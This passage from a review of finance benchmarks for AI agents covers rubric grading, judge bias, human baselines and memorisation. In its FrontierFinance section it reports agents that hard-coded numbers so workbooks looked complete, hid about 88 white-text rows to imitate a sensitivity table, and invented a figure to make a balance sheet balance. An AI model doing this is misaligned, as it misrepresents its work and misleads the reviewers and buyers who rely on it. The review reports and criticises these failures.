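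A rubric is only as objective as its reference answer. Rubric writers were supposed to include a criterion only if 95 out of 100 finance experts would want it in a perfect answer, but nobody tested whether the criteria met that standard. One task asks whether the adjusted operating profit that the software company Dayforce reported "last year" is overstated if capitalized software is a real cost. Companies that capitalize software spread its cost over several years instead of deducting it at once. Dayforce's adjusted figure of $410.5 million leaves that cost out. The reference answer subtracts the year's $90.1 million of software development spending to get $320.4 million. An analyst could instead subtract the year's $70.7 million of amortization on earlier software spending to get $339.8 million. That method is closer to normal accounting, but it would lose the points for the final answer.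 The phrase "last year" also breaks the benchmark's own rule that questions must name a fixed date. These faults are consistent with theagenticanalyst's audit of the public questions.

The ranking also depends on the judge. The two judges almost always agreed on whether a final answer was right, but Claude Opus 4.7's rubric scores for GPT-5.5 were 5.3 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would rank first with Claude as the only judge and third with Gemini as the only judge. Claude Opus 4.7 was more generous to GPT-5.5 than to itself, which is some evidence against simple favoritism.

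Nothing published suggests that BigFinanceBench, with 928 tasks, and Finance Agent v2, with 927 questions, are almost the same set. Rogo built the first and Vals AI the second, the two papers share no named author, and Wang and colleagues cite the 2025 Finance Agent paper as separate earlier work. Rogo's contributors wrote their tasks between September 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders can't rule out a few shared questions, because both companies keep most of their sets private.

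### Prices that change during the test

Finance Agent's questions stay answerable because their dates are fixed, and version 1.1 even tells models to answer as if the day were April 7, 2025. An analyst also needs figures that change by the hour, such as share prices and exchange rates, for which no answer key lasts. Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FINSEARCHCOMP*, set out to test these alongside older data. Their team, mostly from ByteDance, had 70 finance experts help build 635 questions, 337 on global markets and 298 on Greater China. The questions fall into three groups:

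- 244 ask for current data, such as IBM's latest closing price.
- 219 ask for one historical figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on September 27, 2020.
- 172 need an investigation, such as finding the month since January 2010 in which the S&P 500 rose most.

For each question about current data, the experts wrote code that fetches the true value from a financial data service. Hu and colleagues ran the tests after the relevant market had closed, so that the price would not move between the model's answer and the check. An answer for a major stock's price may differ from the true value only by rounding, but an exchange rate passes if it falls within the day's range, with a small margin on either side. If the dollar traded between 7.1855 and 7.1934 yuan, for example, an answer of 7.1905 is correct.

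Hu and colleagues also measured how well people do, which the Finance Agent study did not. Fifty other finance experts answered the questions with search tools. The models were tested in August 2025.

| Share correct (%) | Current data | One historical figure | Investigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global: human experts | 100.0 | 73.3 | 51.4 | 75.0 |
| Global: Grok 4 with web search | 87.3 | 68.1 | 51.2 | 68.9 |
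| Global: GPT-5 Thinking with web search | 76.9 | 67.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| Greater China: human experts | 100.0 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 88.3 |
| Greater China: DouBao with web search | 88.3 | 63.0 | 11.4 | 54.2 |

On questions about global markets, Grok 4 matched the experts at investigations but was well behind them at looking up today's price, the easiest task for people. On Greater China, the best models got only 23.9% of the investigations right. The human scores are surprisingly low for experts who could search. The experts missed a quarter of the single historical figures, perhaps because they hurried or used a database that defines a figure differently, so matching their 51.4% on investigations is a weaker achievement than "expert level" suggests. The models tested are now more than a year old, and their successors would almost certainly do better.

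Models without web search scored at or near zero on questions about current data. Access to the right source mattered nearly as much as access to the web. DeepSeek's R1 got 37.3% of the current-data questions right on DeepSeek's own site and 69.2% on Tencent's Yuanbao app, which connects it to a financial database. Some products that could search didn't do so for historical figures. When asked how much cash Apple used for investing in fiscal 2021, one product gave a wrong figure from memory without opening any source.

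To keep answers objective, Hu and colleagues avoided measures whose calculation varies between databases, such as split-adjusted share prices. One question therefore asks for the unadjusted change from the previous close to Apple's opening price on the day of its latest stock split. The answer is a drop of $371.65, from $499.23 to $127.58. But the split turned each share into four, so the adjusted price rose by $2.77 and shareholders were slightly better off.

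## Can models complete a whole piece of an analyst's work?

Even in BigFinanceBench, which grades every step of a derivation, each task ends in a single answer. An analyst's employer usually wants a finished product, such as a spreadsheet that colleagues can change, a memo for an investment committee or a research report for clients. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can make products like these, which take people days. Two good products can look quite different, so the scores depend even more on the grading than they do for short questions.

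### Pricing a company from a folder of files

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 21 tasks from private equity, where firms buy whole companies to sell later, and investment banking, where firms advise on such deals. A task takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. The model gets a request of about 240 words and a data room, the set of records a buyer examines before a deal. The data rooms average 19 files, such as spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, and some files contradict others.

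The benchmark comes from Julius Research, part of a San Francisco start-up that sells an AI tool for analysing data but didn't enter it in the benchmark. Professionals with backgrounds at firms such as J.P. Morgan, UBS and Evercore wrote the tasks and the rubrics, which average 84 criteria per task. Some criteria concern the output (whether the numbers are right), some the workflow (whether the agent found and used the evidence) and some the judgment (whether the evidence supports the decision).

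Hahn and colleagues published one task in detail. A buyer's investment committee meets that afternoon to discuss a company they call Corliss. The other side wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two new "Quarrie" parts both go into production. The agent has 18 files and must work out what that would cost and which price to put to the committee. The reference solution goes like this, in millions of dollars:

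1. Earnings. EBITDA for 2025 is 7.18 once the records agree. The buyer's pricing rules count earnings from a new program only if it is at least 80% likely to go ahead. Both Quarrie parts need the same approval (95% likely), and each then needs its own field trial (90% each). The chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%, so Quarrie counts for nothing. Other adjustments bring sustainable EBITDA to 7.52.
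2. Value. Comparable companies trade at about 8.7 times EBITDA, which makes Corliss worth 65.7. Subtracting 11.3 of net debt and 0.5 for working capital leaves 53.9, the most the buyer may pay for the shares.
3. Price. One group of shareholders must receive 18.5 in cash at completion, which normally requires a price of 52.06. But the buyer may choose the completion date, and completing on April 1, 2026, just after the anniversary of an earlier share issue, lowers the price to 50.80.
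4. Comparison. The other side's proposal needs 50.60 at completion, and its expected cost is 50.60 + 0.7695 × 3.00 = 52.91. The buyer should offer 50.80 in cash and no later payment.

None of the arithmetic is harder than FinQA's. The difficulty lies in knowing which of 18 files contains the rule that matters.

Each model attempted every task ten times, with web search on, in the software people would normally use to run it. The table shows seven of the 22 configurations.

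| Model | Criteria met | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4 | $8.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2 | $1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3 | $12.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.4% | 34.6–48.8 | $2.84 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8% | 26.1–33.5 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.3% | 23.6–31.3 | $0.13 |

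The top four configurations (the fourth is Claude Sonnet 5.5) are too close to separate statistically, because 21 tasks are few even with ten attempts at each. Larger gaps are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were 0.3 points apart on version 2.1 of Finance Agent but are 25 points apart here. A cheap model that keeps up on questions with a single answer can fall far behind when the work lasts for days. General ability doesn't reliably predict performance on this work either. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equally on its general index in September, but Fable 5.1 trails by 12 points here.

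Hahn and colleagues didn't have professionals attempt the tasks under the same rubrics, so nobody knows whether a good human analyst would score 95% or 75%.

### Wrong inputs and unused evidence

Hahn and colleagues report two common kinds of failure. In one, the model calculates correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the right method to work out how much a company could borrow but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task on drug royalties, they applied the payment caps and milestone rules properly to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel. These mistakes occur in extracting and adjusting figures (stages 2 and 3 of an analyst's work) but become visible only in the valuation.

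A model can also find the evidence and fail to use it. Hahn and colleagues describe an acquisition, almost certainly Corliss, in which a different closing date lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed the saving, although several had noted that the buyer could choose the date. Agents also made little effort to resolve contradictions between what a chief financial officer and an analyst had written. However, Hahn and colleagues had switched off the tool that lets an agent ask its user a question, and a junior analyst would probably have asked.

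Either failure can be tolerable alone but serious when combined with the other. An agent that misses the closing date in the Corliss task will recommend paying 52.06, which is too much but still below the limit of 53.9. If it also values the company on the unadjusted EBITDA of 7.18, the limit drops to 50.9, below the price it calculated the deal requires, and it will advise the committee to reject a good purchase.

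### Building the spreadsheet

Unlike DeepFinance, which supplies the documents, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to fetch them and then build a working financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts and recalculates when someone changes an assumption. Most of the team works at S&P Global, which sells financial data and software to analysts, or at Kensho, its AI subsidiary. Some of them also worked on BizBench, SEC-QA and DocFinQA.

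The 25 tasks cover five types of model, with five tasks each:

- A three-statement model links the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, so that a change in one carries through to the others.
- A discounted cash flow model values a company from its future cash.
- A merger model combines two companies' accounts to see whether earnings per share rise.
- A lender model tests whether a borrower can repay.
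- A leveraged buyout model calculates an investor's return on a company bought mostly with debt.

One buyout task is about Electronic Arts, the video game company. The request gives the price ($210 a share), the $18 billion of new debt and the interest rates. The agent must take the historical figures from SEC filings, forecast five years, calculate the return and write a slide presentation recommending for or against the deal. It can control a computer desktop by mouse and keyboard and can also type commands. The agents generated most of each workbook with one long Python program. GPT-5.4 used the desktop mainly to look for information, Claude Opus 4.6 used it mainly to inspect its spreadsheet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never used the desktop.

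Ten of the tasks have a human comparison. Finance professionals with two to five years' experience built the same models from the same instructions.

| Ten tasks | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest score | 67.6% | 49.2% | 35.3% |
| Workbooks quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 58 minutes | 43 minutes |

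GPT-5.4 beat the experts on three of the ten tasks. In a task-by-task comparison, the experts led it by an average of 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 14, so their lead could be due to chance. Their lead over Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to chance. The experts were also handicapped by being unpaid and working without their usual spreadsheet plug-ins. A finance expert graded the human workbooks, while data annotators who had seldom built a model from scratch graded the AI ones under an analyst's supervision.

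Both models are now several versions old, and their successors would probably score higher. The graders found that the agents were good at extracting figures and summarising documents, but often typed in numbers where a formula belonged, so the spreadsheet looked complete but didn't update. One agent couldn't use Excel's standard function for a sensitivity table and imitated it with about 88 hidden rows in white type. Others made a balance sheet balance by inventing a figure. These faults are harder to spot than a missing section because a reviewer has to open the cells to find them.

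The human experts had the opposite weakness. Their formulas worked, but they sometimes made lazy forecasts, using flat growth rates or short averages that ignored a visible trend.

### What a rubric percentage means

A score of 57.6% on DeepFinance is the share of criteria that the model met, averaged over ten attempts and then over the tasks. A model could earn it by meeting a little over half the criteria on every task, or by doing some tasks almost perfectly and others badly. The score doesn't measure how much of the work was finished or how much of it a firm could have used. Hahn and colleagues didn't publish how many attempts met every criterion.

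The percentage also depends on how the criteria are weighted. DeepFinance counts them equally, while FrontierFinance assigns points, with bigger penalties for mistakes that take longer to fix. The resulting weights can look strange. In the Electronic Arts rubric, copying the historical figures accurately from permitted sources earns up to 100 points, but a well-reasoned revenue forecast earns 15, the same as using the right font and header colours. The agents and the human experts had the rubric while they worked, so the score partly measures how well they followed a checklist.

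An unusable valuation can still receive high marks. Suppose a buyer asks an agent what to pay for Dunmore Pumps, an invented company. The data room includes a management summary that puts adjusted operating income for 2025 at $24 million. Management reached that figure by adding a $4 million charge for closing a factory and $4 million of repairs to the reported $16 million. Adding the factory charge is fair, but Dunmore has to pay for repairs every year, so the right figure is $20 million.

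The agent copies the $24 million and does everything else well. It now has a margin of 12% instead of 10%, so it forecasts operating income of $26.4 million for 2026, or $1.83 a share after interest and tax. At 16 times earnings, that makes a share worth $29.28 instead of $24. A buyer who paid that for all 10 million shares would overpay by $52.8 million. A second agent uses the right figure but writes a thin memo. Here is how the two might score on a rubric of 20 criteria:

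| Criteria | Number | Copied the $24 million | Right figure, thin memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures match the filings | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Adjusted operating income is $20 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast handles growth, interest, tax and share count correctly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiple comes from comparable companies, with reasons | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Value is $24 a share | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memo covers risks, scenarios and sources | 5 | 5 | 1 |
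| Total | 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |

The buyer would be much better off with the memo that scored 70%. Its gaps are obvious and its price is right.

If the rubric also checked operating income, pre-tax profit, net income and earnings per share in each of five forecast years, it would have 20 more criteria. The agent that copied the wrong figure would fail all of them and drop to 18 out of 40, or 45%, while the other would rise to 85%, even though neither workbook had changed. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn against treating each failed check as a separate reasoning mistake.

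Test makers have a few partial remedies. FrontierFinance has a gate that sets a workbook's whole score to zero if it fails. For a buyout model, the gate checks for the wrong filing, the wrong period or a mixture of periods, so it wouldn't catch Dunmore's repairs. The published comparison with human experts apparently omits this penalty, since it marks workbooks that failed the gate but none of the 30 has a score of zero. Finance Agent's "dealbreaker" checks would catch the repairs if someone had made the earnings figure a dealbreaker. Graders can also give credit for a step that follows correctly from a wrong input, which is fairer to the agent but doesn't help the buyer.

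DeepFinance's 22 configurations made 4,620 attempts at tasks whose rubrics average 84 criteria, so grading them took nearly 390,000 verdicts. Models must have made most of these, and Hahn and colleagues don't report how often the graders agreed with experts. Krumdick and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human graders and found that it consistently scored AI workbooks higher. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks, whereas people gave it 70.9% on the ten they marked. The detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones from 0.20 to 0.63, but a judge at that level can still rank two similar workbooks in the wrong order.

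### AI research reports beside professional ones

Deep FinResearch Bench grades reports on general qualities instead of checking for specific facts. It comes from JPMorganChase, a bank that sells investment research to clients and so has a stake in how AI reports compare with human ones. Haque and colleagues used a paid Yahoo Finance subscription to collect 100 professional reports from two unnamed firms, covering 25 companies in two quarters of 2025. Research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. Each agent's prompt included a detailed outline based on the firm's own reports, so that the AI and professional reports had the same sections.

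GPT-5 graded every report on four dimensions, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The table shows the two firms and Google's Gemini, which had the highest average score of the four agents with each outline.

| Dimension | Firm A | Gemini, Firm A's outline | Firm B | Gemini, Firm B's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (expected sections, industry-specific measures) | 2.73 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
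| Assumptions (stated, justified, tested) | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Coherence (sections that agree with one another) | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| Depth (causes, counterarguments, consequences for investors) | 3.73 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Average | 2.84 | 2.31 | 1.96 | 1.78 |

Haque and colleagues conclude that professionals still do better, and each firm's professionals outscored every agent that used that firm's outline. But the gap between the two firms (0.88) is larger than the gap between Firm A and Gemini (0.53). All four agents scored above Firm B's professionals when they followed Firm A's outline, and each lost about half a point when it switched to Firm B's. GPT-5's grades therefore depended heavily on the format. The Firm A averages must also leave out some reports, since 50 whole-number grades can't average 2.73.

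The side-by-side excerpts are more instructive than the grades. On Apple, the professional analyst forecast iPhone unit sales and revenue, and discussed the effect of expected price rises for the iPhone 17. The AI report forecast revenue and margin for the company as a whole, and Haque and colleagues found the same generic template in AI reports on many companies. Professionals also gave a range of share prices, such as $175 if regulators damaged a company's search business and $266 if its dominance lasted. The AI report excerpted on the same page gave a single target of $210.

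The AI reports contradicted themselves in ways that the professional reports almost never did. One assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion, which is 9.9% a year. Another used operating margins of 32–34% in its valuation but forecast 35.1% and 35.3% elsewhere. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research each section separately and never check the report as a whole. On assumptions, though, the professionals scored badly too, and Gemini beat both firms.

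A separate check compared individual claims with the web pages that the AI reports cited. For reports in Firm A's format, the cited page supported 86% of OpenAI's claims, 76% of Perplexity's, 70% of Gemini's and 53% of Grok's. Some unsupported claims were still true. One report correctly gave Amazon's share count as about 10.6 billion but cited a page that doesn't mention it, so an analyst would still have to find a proper source. Professional reports seldom cite sources, so Haque and colleagues had a model search the web for evidence instead, and the results of the two checks can't be compared. The model confirmed 76% of Firm A's claims and marked 5% as wrong, though many of those apparent errors came from rounding or conflicting sources.

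All four agents date from 2025. The benchmark also scores their forecasts and share recommendations against later events.

### Two good reports that disagree

Suppose two analysts write about Dunmore. One keeps the original forecast, values a share at $24 and recommends buying. The other expects the largest customer to take some of its orders elsewhere, forecasts revenue of $185 million and a 9% margin, gets $17.58 by the same method and recommends selling. Both explain their assumptions, and neither has made a mistake.

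Two competent analysts can value the same share differently. A rubric with a criterion such as "values the share at $24" would favor whichever analyst agrees with the rubric's writer. Without such criteria, a rubric can still check whether each report justifies its forecast and names the main risk, which separates competent reports from careless ones. But two competent reports will tie, or differ on details such as formatting.

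DeepFinance avoids the difficulty by putting the rules into the data room. The 80% threshold decides whether Quarrie counts, so two careful analysts should agree. The criterion for the Corliss price lists a "justifiable alternative", but the two prices differ only by rounding (50.803 or 50.804). This makes the grading reliable but leaves out an important part of the job, since the buyer's analysts normally have to argue about where such a threshold should be. Deep FinResearch Bench could grade both Dunmore reports, because none of its dimensions depends on the conclusion, but a good grade would not show which analyst was right.

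In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts see a request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the others by models, and must rank them. This lets them reward a good argument that no rubric writer foresaw. OpenAI made GDPval and sells some of the models tested, although the best model in the 2025 study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including financial and investment analysts and four other finance occupations, such as financial managers and personal financial advisers. Only 220 tasks are public, five for each occupation.

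In 2025, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 2026 figures of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores pool all 44 occupations, from nurses to shipping clerks, so they can't show how well models do an analyst's work. OpenAI also reported 88.5% for GPT-5.5 on investment-banking modeling tasks, according to AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 for autonomous enterprise AI work*, but that test is internal. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page, include neither test.

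Experts' preferences are slow to collect and not very stable. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of ratings. Experts would probably disagree more about reports with opposite recommendations, because a grader may prefer the report that matches their own view of the company.

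A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses were "catastrophic" and roughly another 26% were "bad", but the win rate counts these the same as a loss to a slightly more detailed memo. The $52.8 million mistake in the Dunmore example would count as one loss, and only if the grader noticed it.

Appearance matters too. Claude Opus 4.1, which excelled at layout, came out ahead of GPT-5, which excelled at accuracy. Claude's win rate was 45% on Excel files but 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The tasks also differ between formats, so appearance doesn't explain the whole gap. The comparisons weren't entirely blind either, since Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

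Artificial Analysis runs two successors that make it easier to see what graders reward. Both use Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. On its adaptation of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 44% of comparisons between the two. On AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week projects with thousands of files, it rated about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to winning 63%. AA-Briefcase scores analysis and presentation separately, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on analysis but worse on presentation.

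## Do forecasts from filings hold up against what happened?

The two reports on Dunmore Pumps, an invented company, value a share at $24 and $17.58. Within a year, the company's earnings and share price will show which report was closer. Researchers can score forecasts against either outcome without an annotator or a rubric. Scoring against earnings tests stage 5 of an analyst's work (forecasting), and scoring against share prices comes close to testing stage 7 (the recommendation). However, luck affects outcomes a lot, and a model that forecasts the past may have read the outcome in training.

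### Earnings surprises and abnormal returns

An earnings surprise is the difference between a company's reported earnings per share and what analysts expected, usually the average of their forecasts (the consensus). Suppose every analyst who follows Dunmore expected first-quarter revenue of $55 million at a 10% margin. After $0.5 million of interest and 25% tax, that leaves $3.75 million, or 37.5 cents a share. Dunmore then reports revenue of $50 million at the same margin, so it earns 33.75 cents a share. The surprise is −3.75 cents, or −10%.

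An abnormal return is a share's return minus the whole market's return over the same period. On the day Dunmore files its 10-Q, its share price stays at $20 while the market falls by 1%, so the abnormal return is 0% − (−1%) = +1%. The abnormal return is positive even though the quarter disappointed analysts, apparently because investors had expected worse.

The two measures can differ by much more than that. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tesla, which in April 2025 reported earnings of 27 cents a share against an expected 42, a surprise of −36%. The shares rose by nearly 20% within days, so someone who had predicted the bad quarter and bet against Tesla would have lost money.

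### Ranking companies by their quarterly reports

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, the study that compared finance-specialised models with general ones, uses both kinds of outcome. It covers 45,964 10-Qs from 2001 to 2024. Thirteen fairly small open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each read the management discussion from a filing, typically about 6,500 words, and scored the share's expected abnormal return from −1 to 1.

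For each trading day with at least five filings, the researchers ranked the companies by the model's score and by actual abnormal return, then correlated the two rankings. The average of these correlations over all days is the information coefficient. They calculated it for returns on the first day the market could react to the filing and on the next trading day.

Some prompts also included the company's rank among that day's filers on measures such as revenue, margin, debt and cash. These ranks supply part of the peer comparison an analyst would make (stage 4). The table shows how including them affected the results of Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models.

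| What Qwen3-32B received | Filing day | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Management discussion only | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Ranks only | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Discussion and ranks | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| The same, with names and dates masked | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Masked discussion with another company's ranks | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Across all 13 models, adding the ranks to the discussion raised the coefficient by about 0.009 on the filing day and 0.010 the next day. Adding analysts' expectations didn't help.

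These coefficients are small. If returns are roughly bell-shaped, a coefficient of 0.076 means that the model picks the better of two companies between 52% and 53% of the time. With discussion and ranks, the fifth of companies that Qwen3-32B scored highest beat the lowest-scored fifth by 0.76% on the filing day, before trading costs. Nobody could have earned all of that, because if a company filed at two in the afternoon, the study counted the whole day's return, including the morning before the filing was public. The next-day coefficients are closer to what a trader could use, and they are at most about half as large.

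The task was hard because investors often react to the earnings release before the 10-Q appears. A simple count of positive and negative words in the discussion scored only 0.019 on the filing day.

Two statistical models trained on past returns did better than the word count, scoring 0.071 and 0.074 in 2013–2024. Qwen3-32B scored 0.101 over those years without any such training. But with the same information it averaged only 0.074 over the whole period from 2001, so it must have done much worse in the earlier years. A legitimate cause, such as fuller filings, could explain the difference, but so could the model having memorized more about recent years than distant ones. The study has no separate test on filings from after the models' training.

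The models also forecast next quarter's earnings per share. On average, their forecasts were near the middle of the analysts' forecasts, but only 41% fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts. The strongest models had a smaller error than the median analyst in 40–43% of cases and than the best analyst in 22–25%. When the researchers had the models adjust the consensus up or down instead, 59.5% of the forecasts fell within the analysts' range, but the average error against reported earnings grew.

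### Up or down next year?

A better-known study, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024), reached a more favorable conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement, with no narrative text, and asked whether earnings per share would rise or fall the next year. They removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1, and put every statement into the same format. The full sample has 150,678 company-year pairs from 1968 to 2021, and analysts' forecasts were available for 39,533 of them.

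Their main prompt had GPT-4 imitate an analyst's routine:

1. Describe the notable changes in the statements.
2. Choose financial ratios, write out their formulas and calculate them.
3. Interpret the ratios.
4. Predict a rise or a fall, with reasons, an expected size and a level of confidence.

Kim and colleagues took the median of at least three analysts' forecasts and counted it as "rise" if it was above the year's earnings.

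| Forecast of next year's direction | Right |
|---|---|
| Repeat last year's direction | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.3% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | 52.7% |
| Analysts, four to six months after | 56.6% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.4% |

On the full sample, GPT-4 scored 60.3%, the same as a neural network that the team had trained specially to predict earnings (60.5%).

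The table leaves out an obvious baseline, a program that always answers "rise." Earnings rose in 55.5% of the full sample, and about as often in the part with analyst forecasts, so this program would have been nearly three points more accurate than the analysts' early forecasts and about five points less accurate than GPT-4. On F1, which Kim and colleagues also report, it would have scored 71 on the full sample, against GPT-4's 63.

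The comparison also put the analysts at a disadvantage. They forecast an amount, usually of adjusted earnings, which Kim and colleagues converted to a direction and checked against official GAAP earnings. The results were similar without companies whose adjusted and GAAP earnings moved in different directions, but a direction still discards most of the information in an analyst's forecast. An analyst who forecasts $1.51 after earnings of $1.50 is counted as wrong if the company reports $1.49, although the forecast was off by only two cents.

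Studies that score forecasts of the earnings amount find analysts more accurate. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts* tested GPT-4 on 2,344 earnings press releases and found its forecasts less accurate than the analyst consensus, though they improved for companies with clearer, more specific disclosures. The next-quarter earnings results in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* also favour analysts. However, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 and analysts each contributed information the other missed. GPT-4's predictions added most where analysts disagreed or tended to be biased, while analysts handled loss-making companies better.

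*Caution Ahead* (2025) argues that much of the apparent skill of AI models in accounting and finance comes from artefacts of the models, because they reason very poorly with numbers and commercial models have significant look-ahead bias. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes an experiment in which altering the numbers in financial statements reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance. The experimenters suspected that the models had been relying on memory.

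### How the future gets into a forecast of the past

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecast about the past with a model whose training data already includes the outcome. In ordinary backtesting, which means trying a strategy on historical data, researchers prevent it by feeding in only data from before the forecast date. With a language model that isn't enough:

1. A researcher takes an article about house prices from 2007 and asks a model whether it is good or bad news.
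2. The article contains nothing from after 2007, so the input is clean.
3. The model's training data ran to 2023, and the model learned from thousands of accounts of the 2008 crash.
4. It rates the article "negative", where a model trained only on text up to 2007 might have rated it "optimistic".
5. House prices duly fall, and the researcher records a correct forecast.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues formalized this. Let θ be the model's trained parameters and θₜ the parameters that the same training would have produced from data up to date *t*. The researcher wants the answer the model would give with θₜ but can observe only the answer it gives with θ. A correct answer may come from analysis or from memory. A wrong answer doesn't settle the question either, because the model may be reproducing the mistaken views of the time. They proved that no instruction in the prompt can recover the θₜ answer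 from the observed one.

Lookahead bias affects only tasks whose answer would change if the analyst knew the future. Copying revenue from a 10-K isn't such a task, and neither are most questions in FinQA and FinanceBench, though a model may have memorised their answers. Judging sentiment, identifying important risks and forecasting are exposed. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* found the bias in risk factors that models predicted from earnings calls. Lopez-Lira and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model included COVID-19 among companies' pre-pandemic risks.

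To see how much a model remembers, they asked GPT-4o for figures by name and date. Its training data ended in October 2023.

| Asked of GPT-4o | Before October 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90% right | 21% right |
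| Meta's month-end share price, average error | 0.4% | 29.6% |

In the decade before the training cutoff, the average error in recalled month-end share prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. Backtests on large, famous companies are therefore the most exposed to memorization.

Even when a system instruction restricted GPT-4o to information from before 2011, it was 98% accurate at saying whether US output growth exceeded 2.5% in later quarters, the same as for earlier ones. Repeating the restriction in the user's message made it refuse to answer for most of the later quarters. Its accuracy on the rest fell to 69%, but nobody can tell whether it had stopped using its knowledge of those quarters or was only simulating ignorance.

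### What the remedies cost

Removing names and dates takes little effort and keeps decades of data usable, but it often fails to hide which company a text is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stripped names, dates, places and numbers from chief executives' opening remarks on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. Given single headlines about the largest firms, it named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Masking works better on shorter texts, but they also contain less to analyse.

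Kim and colleagues used only numbers, which should reduce the risk of recall further. They asked GPT-4 for the ten most likely companies behind each of 10,000 statements, and its list included the right one 0.07% of the time. It mostly named famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, whatever the figures, and nearly always guessed a year between 2019 and 2021. This failure doesn't prove that the model remembers nothing useful, by Lopez-Lira and colleagues' reasoning, because another prompt might draw out the memory. Still, GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply in 2008–09 and 2020, which would be surprising if it had recognised the year.

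Masking in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* was weaker because it removed names, tickers and dates but left the other numbers in. The filing-day coefficient hardly fell, but the next-day coefficient fell by more than a quarter. The study concludes that the signal doesn't depend on recalling outcomes from explicit identifiers. That is reasonable for explicit identifiers, but a paragraph with a company's exact revenue in it can identify the company almost as well as its name.

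A drop in score after masking doesn't prove look-ahead bias either. Glasserman and Lin (2024), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, describe a second effect, "distraction", in which a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news. Masking removes both effects, so the score can rise or fall.

The cleanest test on existing data uses results from after the model's training cutoff, which it can't have memorized, but this leaves a small sample. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 2022 statements and asked about 2023 earnings, it was right 59.0% of the time, about the same as the neural network's 59.1%. That is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain the main result, although it rests on a single year.

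The memory study gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's two previous closes and asked for the next one, which amounts to a small test of market timing. Before the cutoff, the model got the direction right on 80.8% of days. After the cutoff, it was right on 54.4% of the 319 days it answered. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing at random. The market also rose strongly in that period, so always answering "up" may have done as well.

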